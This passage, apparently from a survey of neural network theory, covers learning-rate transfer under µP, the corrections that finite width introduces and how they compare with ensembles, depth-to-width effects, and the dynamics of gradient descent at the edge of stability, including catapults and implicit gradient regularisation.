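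In the largest models, standard initialisation with a separate learning rate for each layer reached a loss of 2.572, and the best µP model reached 2.590. Tuning the constants, which the theory does not specify, had reduced this gap from 0.070 to 0.018. Much of the apparent advantage of one rule over another therefore came from the choice of constants.

### How fast the best learning rate settles

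Tuning the learning rate on a small model for use on a larger one requires that the best rate has nearly stopped changing by the small model's width. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) shows that convergence alone doesn't guarantee this. In one of its two-layer µP networks, the rate that worked best up to width 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks.

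They compare three gaps between width n and infinite width:

- a_n is the difference in loss when each network uses its own best rate.
- b_n is the difference between the two best rates.
- c_n is the extra loss from training the infinite network at the rate that was best for width n.

Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so c_n is proportional to b_n². Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if c_n shrinks faster than a_n. For example, if a_n and b_n both fall like 1/√n, then c_n falls like 1/n, so making the small model 16 times wider divides a_n by 4 and c_n by 16. They prove that, when the gaps follow power laws, tuning a small model eventually beats tuning the large one directly for the same computing budget if and only if transfer is fast.

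Whether transfer is fast depends on the task. For a two-layer network trained to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a sphere, the best learning rate was still drifting at large widths, and c_n shrank no faster than a_n. But for a small language model, the rate tuned at width 128 was essentially optimal up to width 2,048, even though the loss kept improving with width.

Ghosh and colleagues explain this by splitting the improvement in loss by direction in each weight matrix. About 60 directions produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. These directions largely determined the best learning rate. Extra width helped mainly in the remaining directions, where the learning rate mattered less. The evidence is qualitative. Learning rate transfer was also noticeably worse with Muon, an optimiser that spreads each update more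 evenly across directions.

### What the proofs cover

Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP*, gives the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero value as width grows in a network of any depth. The proof covers linear networks with L trainable hidden matrices between fixed random input and output layers, trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error.

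The proof relies on the network's output being a polynomial in the learning rate η after any number of steps. After one step, every term above the first power of η vanishes as the width grows, so the loss becomes a parabola in η, and Hayou can calculate its minimum. For a single training example whose input has coordinates of average squared size 1, the best learning rate approaches 1/L, with an error of at most order 1/√n at width n. In experiments, the error shrank as 1/√n up to width 1,024 and then shrank faster, for reasons Hayou could not explain.

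From the second step onwards, the infinite-width output contains higher powers of η. With three trainable matrices, for instance, it contains a term in η⁸ after two steps. Hayou proves that the coefficients still converge, and that the best learning rate therefore converges too if the limiting loss has a single minimum. But the proof gives no speed of convergence after the first step, so a developer can't use it to work out how wide the small model needs to be.

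*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) derives speeds of learning rate transfer for a simpler network with one trainable matrix. It lets the number of steps T grow with the width n, and proves that transfer remains fast if T grows more slowly than √n.

Their numerical example has four training examples and four error patterns, with eigenvalues 7, 4, 2 and 1. Each step multiplies a pattern by 1 − ηλ/4, where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. At η = 1, the patterns with eigenvalues 7 and 1 are multiplied by −0.75 and 0.75, so they shrink equally fast. A higher rate would slow the decay of the pattern with eigenvalue 7, and a lower rate would slow the decay of the one with eigenvalue 1, so the best rate for the infinite network approaches 1 as the run length T grows. At finite width, random initial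 weights shift the eigenvalues slightly, which moves the best rate by order 1/√n.

The three gaps then have explicit sizes. Write q for the shrinkage factor, 0.75 in the example:

a_n ~ T q^(2T−1)/√n,  b_n ~ 1/√n,  c_n ~ T² q^(2T−2)/n

The ratio c_n/a_n is of order T/(q√n), which goes to zero only if T grows more slowly than √n. A network four times as wide can therefore train for twice as many steps with the same ratio. Simulations with widths from 256 to about a million and 5 to 16 training steps agreed with these rates.

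Fast transfer can fail even for a fixed number of steps T. If all the positive eigenvalues are equal, b_n still falls like 1/√n, but a_n and c_n both fall like n^(−T). Transfer fails only relative to a_n, since using the transferred learning rate adds very little loss.

Practical training runs are far from meeting the √n condition. Olmo 3 32B has a hidden size of 5,120, whose square root is about 72, and it trained for nearly 700,000 steps. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so transfer could still be fast in such a run, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem's model is also less like a feature-learning network than its µP scaling suggests. Sakai and Imaizumi point out that, because only one matrix is trainable, training is equivalent to linear regression on fixed random features.

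### A puzzle under standard initialisation

Many developers don't use µP, but start from standard initial weights and tune a single learning rate for all layers at each model size. According to the infinite-width theory, this should work badly, because rates that shrink more slowly than 1/n should make the logits grow without bound, and rates of order 1/n should stop the features from changing. Yet networks trained this way learn features well, and their best rates often fall only about as fast as 1/√n. At that scaling, the best rate for a network 16 times wider is about 4 times smaller, rather than 16 times smaller as the theory implies.

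The predicted growth comes from the output layer. One step changes a logit by η(x · x) times the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit. Since x · x is of order n, a learning rate η of 1/√n changes the logits by order √n, which is four times as much in the network that is 16 times wider.

The catapult effect, in which a network recovers from this kind of initial blow-up by moving to a region of lower curvature, can't by itself explain the larger rates, at least in a simple model that Haas and colleagues studied. They trained a two-layer linear network repeatedly on one example with squared error. Under standard initialisation, both the loss and its curvature rose early in training once the learning rate exceeded order 1/n, and in simulations the largest stable constant rate scaled as 1/n.

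The other explanation was that the alignment between updates and activations fades during training. If the two became effectively independent, their products would grow like √n instead of n. The largest safe learning rate would then rise from 1/n to 1/√n, and this increase exactly matches the discrepancy.

Everett and colleagues had reported measurements that seemed to support this. They measured alignment as the power of n by which it enlarges a layer's output, which is 0.5 when weights and activations are independent and 1 when they are fully aligned. This exponent started at 0.5, changed a lot during training, and peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 in the output layer with Adam and standard initialisation. They concluded that the theory's assumption of full alignment might be too cautious.

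Haas and colleagues object that this measure uses the whole weight matrix, in which the initial weights mask the updates. For the hidden layer described earlier, with n = 10,000, initial weights of 0.01 and perfectly aligned updates of 0.0001, the measure gives about 0.54 for the whole matrix but 1 for the updates alone.

They therefore measured the alignment of ΔW with x and of W₀ with Δx separately, in transformers trained with AdamW. Alignment often fell during training, but by similar amounts at every width. To explain the puzzle, it would have had to shrink with width n as n^(−0.5), but the measured exponents were much closer to zero. The measurements covered about 2,000 batches, whereas Everett and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps, so the measurements don't rule out a loss of alignment later in training.

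### Why cross-entropy tolerates larger steps

Haas and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the loss function. Under squared error, the gradient with respect to the network's output f is f − y, which grows with the output. A large output causes a large update, which makes the next output even larger. Under cross-entropy, the gradient is softmax(f) − y, whose entries cannot exceed 1 in absolute value.

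Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong class a logit of 5 and the right class a logit of 0. The cross-entropy gradient on the wrong logit is 0.993, and it rises only to 1.000 if that logit grows to 20. Under squared error with a target of 0, the gradient would rise from 5 to 20. Because the cross-entropy gradient is bounded, larger logits don't keep producing larger gradients, so the logits can diverge without destabilising the rest of the network.

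The hidden layers then limit the learning rate. Under standard initialisation, the gradient reaching a hidden unit is of order 1/√n, because it passes back through output weights of that size. One step changes the unit by η × 1/√n × n, or η√n. The change stays bounded if η is of order 1/√n, and at that rate the hidden features keep changing by order one.

Haas and colleagues call learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n the controlled divergence regime. The table gives their results for networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. Their argument for rates above 1/√n under cross-entropy is heuristic.

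| Learning rate as width grows | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/n or smaller | Stable, but features stop changing | Stable, but features stop changing |
| Between 1/n and 1/√n | Training diverges | Logits diverge, training is stable, feature change fades with width |
| Order 1/√n | Training diverges | Logits diverge, training is stable, hidden features keep changing |
| Larger than 1/√n | Training diverges | Training diverges |

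They tested these predictions on fully connected image classifiers up to width 16,384 and on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, the largest stable learning rate closely followed 1/√n for deep classifiers and language models. With squared error, the largest stable rate for the classifiers followed roughly 1/n. The best rates were usually close to the largest stable ones. The theory also predicts that the choice of loss matters less under µP, where the logits don't diverge. In eight-layer classifiers, cross-entropy did outperform squared error by a wider margin under standard initialisation than under µP.

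The original bound was therefore correct for squared error, and the mistake was to apply it to networks trained with cross-entropy. An error caused by finite width, the most obvious difference between the theory and a real network, should shrink as networks get wider, but this one increases. The two scaling rules differ by a factor of 4 for a network 16 times wider and by a factor of 16 for one 256 times wider.

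The exponent depends on the architecture and optimiser as well as the loss function. Two-layer networks have no hidden matrix that could become unstable, so their learning rate can stay constant as width grows. With Adam, which rescales the gradients, hidden layers become unstable at learning rates above order 1/n even under cross-entropy, and deep fully connected networks followed that rule.

The best learning rate for transformers trained with AdamW nevertheless scaled roughly as 1/√n. Haas and colleagues linked this to layer normalisation, which rescales activations and then multiplies them by trainable weights. When they removed those weights, the exponent moved from about −1/2 towards −1. So the best scaling for language models trained in the usual way depends on the loss, the optimiser and the architecture together.

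Diverging logits also limit how far a rule tuned on small models can be trusted. Everett and colleagues recommend standard initialisation with µP learning rates for Adam, and this combination transferred well in their language models. But Haas and colleagues found that its best learning rate fell as width increased on image datasets. They suggest that this happens once the width is much larger than the number of outputs. An image classifier may have ten outputs, while a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, so the problem might not appear in language models until they are far wider.

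Large logits also produce probabilities close to 0 or 1. Haas and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why networks trained under standard initialisation are often overconfident, and that wide µP networks may give better-calibrated probabilities. They did not test either idea.

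## Errors from finite width

A trained network of finite width differs from its infinite-width limit in two ways. Its predictions depend on its random initial weights, and their average over many initialisations differs slightly from the limit's prediction. Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the first error but not the second.

### Variance and finite-width bias

Let f(x) be a trained network's prediction, f̄(x) the average of that prediction over random initial weights, and y the target. The expected squared error splits exactly into two terms:

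E(f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + E(f − f̄)²

The average loss of a finite-width network can be split into the loss of a very large ensemble and the variance over initialisations. The ensemble averages the outputs of many networks trained from different initial weights. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) defines finite-width bias as the gap between such an ensemble and the infinite-width network.

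If the network is wide enough, f̄ differs from the infinite-width prediction f_∞ by about b/n for some b, while a single network strays from f̄ by order 1/√n. The variance therefore falls as 1/n. The bias is

(f̄ − y)² − (f_∞ − y)² ≈ 2(f_∞ − y) b/n

This also falls as 1/n, or as 1/n² if the infinite-width network already fits the target. The formula allows it to be positive or negative, so mathematically a finite network could do better on average than its infinite-width limit.

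The split between bias and variance matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose the infinite-width loss is 1.00. At width n = 256, bias adds 0.08 and variance adds 0.04, and both fall as 1/n.

| Model (invented numbers) | Bias | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, width 256 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.12 |
| Ensemble of four, width 256 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| One network, width 512 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
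| One network, width 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

Using an ensemble of four networks cuts the variance exactly as much as making one network four times as wide, so the difference between 1.09 and 1.03 is entirely due to bias. Hidden weight matrices have n² entries, so the wide network has about 16 times as many parameters as one narrow network, while the ensemble has only four times as many. A single network of width 512 has about as many parameters as the ensemble and does better here. The ensemble would do better if the variance at width 256 were more than twice the bias.

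### Where the corrections come from

The kernel regime gives the simplest derivation. With one training example and an initial output of zero, the error at time t is y exp(−Kt), where the kernel value K varies between initialisations with variance κ/n. A small change δ in K changes the error by −t y exp(−Kt) δ, so the variance of the error is

κ y² t² exp(−2Kt)/n

The spread in the error caused by kernel fluctuations starts at zero, peaks at t = 1/K and disappears as the network fits the example. The fluctuations also raise the average error. Because the exponential is convex, a kernel below the average K̄ increases the error more than a kernel equally far above it reduces the error, so the average error is about 1 + κt²/(2n) times exp(−K̄t) y. The average kernel also differs from its infinite-width value by order 1/n.

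Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, extend this kind of calculation to networks that learn features. They show, at a physicist's level of rigour, that averages of predictions and kernels can be expanded in powers of 1/n. They checked the leading terms on 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. By the end of training, the variance had vanished on the training example but not on a test input, where stronger feature learning reduced it.

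The infinite-width approximation gets worse as the training set grows. In a two-layer linear network of width n trained on m examples, each example adds its own fluctuation, so the total variance is of order m/n. The leading finite-width correction fails once m is comparable to n, and practical datasets have far more examples than a layer has units.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight six-layer convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10. Ensembles of narrow networks learned more slowly than ensembles of wide ones. For wide networks, the fitted speed at which an ensemble's loss fell changed linearly with 1/n, where n is the width, but it began to deviate from this trend below a width of about 100. When they rescaled time by this speed, the ensembles' training loss curves coincided. Most of the bias in training loss therefore arose because narrow networks followed almost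 the same curve more slowly.

First-order corrections can be accurate at much smaller widths for simpler quantities. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, computed them for the statistics of the neural tangent kernel and found that they agreed with sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

### Consistency across widths

Vyas and colleagues ran the main test of whether practical networks resemble their feature-learning limit. They trained networks of different widths under µP, mostly without repeating data. Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so they used their widest network as a stand-in and checked whether the narrower ones approached it steadily as width increased.

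| Task | Network | Width needed for near-consistent loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18, a residual convolutional network | About 128 channels, for one full pass |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | ResNet-18 | About 512 channels, for four passes with heavily altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia text | Four-layer transformer | About 4,000, for one full pass |

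Practitioners use widths like these. Besides having similar losses, networks of different widths gave similar logits on individual test inputs, and their internal activations had similar distributions even after training had changed them. In transformers, the attention matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, also converged. On CIFAR-5m, even the early jumps in loss caused by small batches and large learning rates matched across widths.

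This agreement across widths depended on the scaling rule. When Vyas and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under the NTK scaling instead, the networks' behaviour varied over the same range of widths. The wider networks trained more slowly because they learned features more slowly.

Differences between successive widths can shrink even if no limit exists, just as the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink while their sum grows without bound. Vyas and colleagues therefore fitted the training loss to C n^(−β) + D, where n is the width and D is the loss at infinite width, and got a close fit for both ImageNet and Wikitext-103. But β depended on the task and was far from the 1 that the 1/n series predicts. Late in training, the networks still appear to approach a limit, but the series doesn't explain the rate.

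### How the gap grows during training

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, sufficiently wide networks all had the same loss curve early in training. The narrower ones later had higher loss than the wider ones, and the wider a network was, the later this gap appeared. The width needed to approximate the infinite-width limit therefore grows with training time.

This limits what we can infer about a modern language model from the figure of 4,000. Olmo 3 32B is wider, at 5,120, but it was trained on roughly 50,000 times as much text as Wikitext-103 contains. The pointwise comparison for language also averaged over 100 test points, too few to show whether networks of different widths agree on a rare kind of prompt.

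Vyas and colleagues found that most of the gap between narrow and wide networks late in training came from bias, which averaging does not remove. Ensembles of narrow networks did worse than a single wide network, and the difference was larger on harder tasks. In the kernel comparison by Lee and colleagues, however, averaging closed nearly all of the gap for fully connected networks.

To find the source of the bias, Vyas and colleagues studied networks in the kernel regime that learned a simple polynomial. The loss there is a sum over error patterns:

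L(t) = Σ_k s_k exp(−2λ_k t)

Here λ_k is the speed at which the network learns pattern k, and s_k is that pattern's share of the target. Width barely changed the speeds, but narrow networks had more of the target in slow patterns. In an invented example with speeds of 2 and 0.1, the slow pattern holds 10 per cent of the target at infinite width and 15 per cent in a narrow network. At t = 5 the fast pattern adds almost nothing to the loss, which is 0.037 at infinite width and 0.055 in the narrow network. The kernels of trained ResNets showed the same tendency, though strong feature learning can weaken it.

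### Larger language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They made 72 comparisons between public language models of similar size, some differing only in seed and others in training recipe, and added 35 settings of their own small character-level models.

Their split suits the cross-entropy loss. They average the members' log-probabilities, which makes the ensemble's loss lower than the members' average loss by exactly the amount that the members disagree. The remaining loss above the unavoidable minimum is error that all the members share. This shared error is broader than finite-width bias because it includes the effects of limited data as well as limited size.

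Disagreement fell as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. Under the 1/n theory it should fall much faster: at fixed depth N grows roughly as n², so 16 times as many parameters should reduce the variance by a factor of 4. For the DataDecide models trained on the C4 web dataset, the measured exponents imply that disagreement falls by a factor of only 1.6, and shared error by about 1.9. These results don't cleanly refute the theory, because model families often change depth and training data along with width. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that disagreement falls slowly because it is increasingly concentrated on tokens that are hard to predict.

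Since shared error falls faster than disagreement, ensembles should become more competitive as size increases. At equal total parameters and equal data, most ensembles still did worse than one larger model, but the gap generally narrowed as size increased. On some specialised data, such as chess games and chemical formulas, ensembles sometimes did better. The estimates of shared error, unlike the measured decline in disagreement, depend on the unavoidable loss on text, which nobody knows precisely.

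### Depth against width

The corrections so far assumed a fixed number of layers. In a plain deep network, where each layer feeds only the next, small random errors multiply. Under the usual initialisation for ReLU networks, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the variance of the squared length, relative to its squared mean, is

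(1 + 5/n)^L − 1 ≈ exp(5L/n) − 1

With 10 layers of width 1,000, this is about 0.05. With 100 layers of the same width it is 0.65, and increasing both width and depth tenfold from there leaves it unchanged. Hanin and Nica (2019) proved in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* that fluctuations in the kernel of such networks also grow exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio, L/n. The kernel therefore stays random when depth and width go to infinity together.

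The order in which width and depth go to infinity changes the answer. The variance is zero at every depth if the width goes to infinity first, but grows without bound if the depth does. If depth L and width n grow in a fixed ratio, L = cn, the variance approaches exp(5c) − 1. A correct theorem about infinitely wide networks of fixed depth can therefore be of little use for understanding a network that is both deep and wide.

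*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* uses the ratio of depth to width, L/n, to set the size of finite-width corrections. It derives a best value for this ratio and shows that residual connections raise it.

Finite-width errors also depend on initialisation. Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, compared three initialisation phases. In the ordered phase, different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic phase, similar inputs become less alike. The edge of chaos lies between the two. Kernel fluctuations grew exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and at the edge, but not in the ordered phase, which was the only one where the kernel of a deep network could stay constant during training.

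The exponential formula doesn't apply directly to language models, which use residual connections and normalisation. Simon and colleagues note that with a sensible scaling rule, the width and depth limits of residual networks can be taken in either order. But these networks have more than one infinite-depth limit. The signal changes smoothly through the network if each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, but follows a random path if the contribution shrinks as 1/√L. Transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits, and researchers have not settled which limit is more useful.

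### Width, data and batch size

A similar problem arises with data. A common scaling law for language models, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use, gives the loss for N parameters and D training tokens as

L = E + a N^(−α) + b D^(−β)

Letting N go to infinity at fixed D removes the second term, and with it every prediction about how loss depends on model size. If α = β, the best split of a fixed computing budget between N and D makes the second and third terms equal, so the infinite-size theory omits half of the reducible loss.

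Theorists therefore often send data and model size to infinity together, with their ratio fixed. Simon and colleagues think such joint limits are probably necessary to explain how loss falls when developers enlarge models and datasets in proportion. Vyas and colleagues' results don't cover this case, because their evidence for consistency comes from increasing width while training time stays fixed. They caution that they make no claim about limits in which both increase.

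Batch size can cause the same problem. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so its rank (the number of independent directions in it) can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. It also can't exceed the width. At infinite width with a fixed batch, the number of tokens limits the rank, but in a run like that of Olmo 3 32B, the width limits it because a batch holds far more tokens than a layer has units.

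This difference matters for optimisers that amplify the weak directions of a gradient matrix. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) identifies it as a cause of failures in learning-rate transfer. The paper also reports µP transformers whose loss curves agreed across widths, with wider networks always reaching lower loss, so a limit can describe the loss well but the optimiser's behaviour badly. Splitting the matrices into blocks and normalising the size of the updates reduced the discrepancy.

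### When wider networks do worse

The Discretization Hypothesis implies that finite size typically reduces performance. Most of the µP results above are consistent with this, but in several experiments wider or larger networks did worse.

Bordelon and Pehlevan explain that, under the NTK scaling, finite width adds variance, which hurts performance, but also lets the features change a little, which can help. A narrow network may therefore perform better or worse than a wide one. µP removes the narrow network's advantage by keeping feature learning at every width.

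Finite-width errors can be larger when training repeats its data. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the test loss converged as width increased, but the training loss kept changing even among the widest networks. When they used 50,000 images and corrupted half of the labels, single networks of different widths disagreed substantially on the test set, and some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Wider networks may memorise wrong labels sooner, which would explain this result, but the experiment did not test this. Vyas and colleagues suspect that such reversals occur only when training repeats its data.

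Language models can show a similar reversal. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit computation. With standard weight decay, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each. When they raised the weight decay, to more than 30 times the usual value for the largest models, larger models did better, as expected. The loss then followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, with N in billions of parameters, so a single infinitely large model should reach a loss of 3.43.

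Averaging the outputs of three 300-million-parameter models already gave a lower loss than that limit, and the extrapolated loss for infinitely many such models was 3.34. The extrapolated limits for single models varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. Increasing both the size and the number of models lowered the limit further. In this setting, growing a single model does not seem to remove the error that averaging removes, although the simple 1/n theory predicts that it would. The runs reused their data and changed several settings along with model size, so they fall outside the conditions of that theory.

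However, the ensembles' advantage does not come from finite size. Kim and colleagues trained one model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and also beat the 3.43 limit. None of these cases meets Simon and colleagues' test for falsifying the hypothesis, because in each case another remedy exists or has not been ruled out. µP restores feature learning, stronger weight decay prevents the reversal in language models, and averaging helps large models too. Nobody has shown that a similar remedy works for the corrupted labels.

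## Small learning rates and the effects of finite steps

Gradient flow is the continuous path that gradient descent approaches as the learning rate η goes to zero. It obeys

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

and one step of gradient descent covers a time η along it. Several of the exact results in the previous sections assume gradient flow, including the exponential solution for the kernel regime. A network that trains on all its data at every step, with a learning rate large enough to be practical, typically follows this path early in training and then leaves it.

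### What gradient flow makes provable

By the chain rule, dL/dt = −‖∇L‖². Under gradient flow the loss can therefore never rise, however sharply it curves.

Gradient flow also keeps some quantities constant. The smallest example is a linear network with two weights, f = ab, trained on one example with target y and loss ½(ab − y)². The weights follow

da/dt = (y − ab) b  and  db/dt = (y − ab) a

so a² − b² never changes. Every pair of weights with ab = y fits the example perfectly, and the conserved quantity determines which of these pairs training reaches. With y = 2 and a start at a = 3, b = 0, gradient flow must end where ab = 2 and a² − b² = 9, which is at about a = 3.07, b = 0.65.

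If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and their product s = ab follows ds/dt = 2s(y − s). The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from s = 0.01, the network learns half of a target of y = 4 by t = 0.75, but takes until t = 2.3 to learn half of a target of y = 1. With suitable initial weights, training in a larger two-layer linear network splits into separate copies of this equation, one for each pattern in the data, so such networks learn the strongest patterns first.

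### Where finite steps become unstable

Suppose the loss is ½λe², where e is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies e by 1 − ηλ. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by exp(−ηλ).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the error by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. Over the same time, gradient flow would shrink the error to 0.22 of its size without crossing the minimum. At curvature 20, the factor is −1, and the error changes sign at every step without shrinking. At curvature 21, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. Under gradient flow, higher curvature would instead make the error shrink faster.

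The boundary lies at a curvature of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In a network with many weights, the relevant curvature is the sharpness S, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the loss's matrix of second derivatives). *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) states the classical guarantee, the descent lemma, that if the sharpness never exceeds ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηℓ)/2 times the squared gradient norm. The guarantee disappears once ℓ reaches 2/η, so the traditional advice is to choose a learning rate below 2/S.

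### The edge of stability

Networks routinely train beyond this boundary, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. They first chose a learning rate of 2/600, small enough to keep training stable. With squared error, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network reached 99 per cent accuracy, a rise they call progressive sharpening.

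They then trained the same network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, as the quadratic example predicts. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200, while the loss kept falling over long stretches despite many short rises. This regime is called the edge of stability. The pattern held for many architectures and tasks, and Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning.

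The learning rate caps the sharpness. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when the network was back at the edge of stability. Under gradient flow, which has no such cap, the sharpness of a VGG, a standard convolutional image network, rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 to stay below the stability threshold at that peak. Rates small enough to stay below the threshold also waste computation. Training one smaller network with cross-entropy took 3,700 steps at a stable rate and 1,000 at a larger one.

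Progressive sharpening depends on the loss function and the network's width. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training, because the loss curves less once the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Wider networks sharpen less, and in the infinite-width kernel regime the sharpness doesn't change. In that regime, a learning rate that is stable at the start of training remains stable throughout, so the kernel theory doesn't predict the edge of stability.

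Cohen, Kaur and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the main theories since then have assumed it without giving a mechanism.

### Catapults

A network can also start above the threshold. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* analyses this case in a two-layer linear network, f = u·v/√n, where u and v are lists of n weights. Take a single training example with a target of zero. The neural tangent kernel is then one number, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, and it nearly equals the sharpness while f is small compared with √n. One step of gradient descent changes the two quantities as follows:

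f → f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)
λ → λ − (ηf²/n)(4 − ηλ)

At infinite width, the terms with f²/n vanish, so λ stays constant and f diverges whenever ηλ exceeds 2. At finite width, f grows until f²/n is no longer negligible. If ηλ is below 4, λ then falls and training becomes stable again, a recovery called the catapult effect.

For example, iterating the two equations from f = 1 and λ = 21, with n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, makes f grow to a little over 70 in about 50 steps, which raises the loss about 5,000-fold. By then λ has fallen to 20. The output f then shrinks towards zero, and λ settles near 19.

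The wider the network, the larger f must become before λ changes appreciably. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) puts the time this takes at order log n. A network taken to infinite width first therefore never recovers, so the order of limits matters again. ReLU networks can tolerate even higher learning rates. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* conjectures a maximum of about 12/λ₀, six times the limit for a linear model, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, and confirms it in many cases.

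### Self-stabilisation

A catapult lowers the sharpness once, at the start of training. At the edge of stability, progressive sharpening keeps raising the sharpness, so some effect must repeatedly lower it. Damian and colleagues traced that effect to the third derivative of the loss.

Suppose the weights are displaced from a reference point θ by a distance z along u, the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

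∇L(θ + zu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + zSu + ½z²∇S

The middle term makes the weights bounce back and forth along u. The last term comes from the third derivative, which in this direction equals the gradient of the sharpness. When z changes sign at every step, the middle term cancels over two steps, but the last term doesn't because z² is always positive. Each step therefore also moves the weights by −½ηz²∇S, which lowers the sharpness.

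Write q for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a simplified version of their argument, Damian and colleagues obtain

z → −(1 + ηq) z
q → q + η(α − ½βz²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly progressive sharpening raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². While the oscillation is small, q rises steadily. Once q is positive, the oscillation grows exponentially. When |z| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall, and at twice that amplitude it falls three times as fast as it would rise without the oscillation. After q becomes negative, the oscillation dies away and the cycle starts again. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation.

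In *Self-Stabilization: The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent at the Edge of Stability*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a constrained path. On that path, each step lowers the loss and then projects the weights back into the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. The proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one Hessian eigenvalue is near this threshold. The second assumption often fails in real networks, where several eigenvalues reach the threshold during training. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously analysed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

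### The first correction to gradient flow

Before this work on oscillations, theorists had tried to correct gradient flow directly. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a slightly different flow that passes closer to the actual steps of gradient descent. Suppose this flow is dθ/dt = −∇L + ηg, where g is unknown. After a time η, it has moved the weights from θ to

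θ − η∇L + η²(g + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³

where H is the Hessian. Gradient descent moves them to θ − η∇L, so the η² term must vanish. This requires g = −½H∇L, which equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is therefore gradient flow on a modified loss:

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

The correction reduces the error in a single step from order η² to order η³. Barrett and Dherin call the extra term implicit gradient regularisation, because gradient descent behaves as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original, but the penalty can change which of them training reaches.

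In the two-weight network, one step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r = y − ab is the remaining error. From a = 3, b = 0 with y = 2 and η = 0.1, the first step reduces a² − b² from 9 to 8.64. Larger learning rates reduce this difference more over a whole run, so training ends at a solution with a smaller a² + b², which is also the sharpness at that solution. Barrett and Dherin saw the same pattern in simulations of this network.

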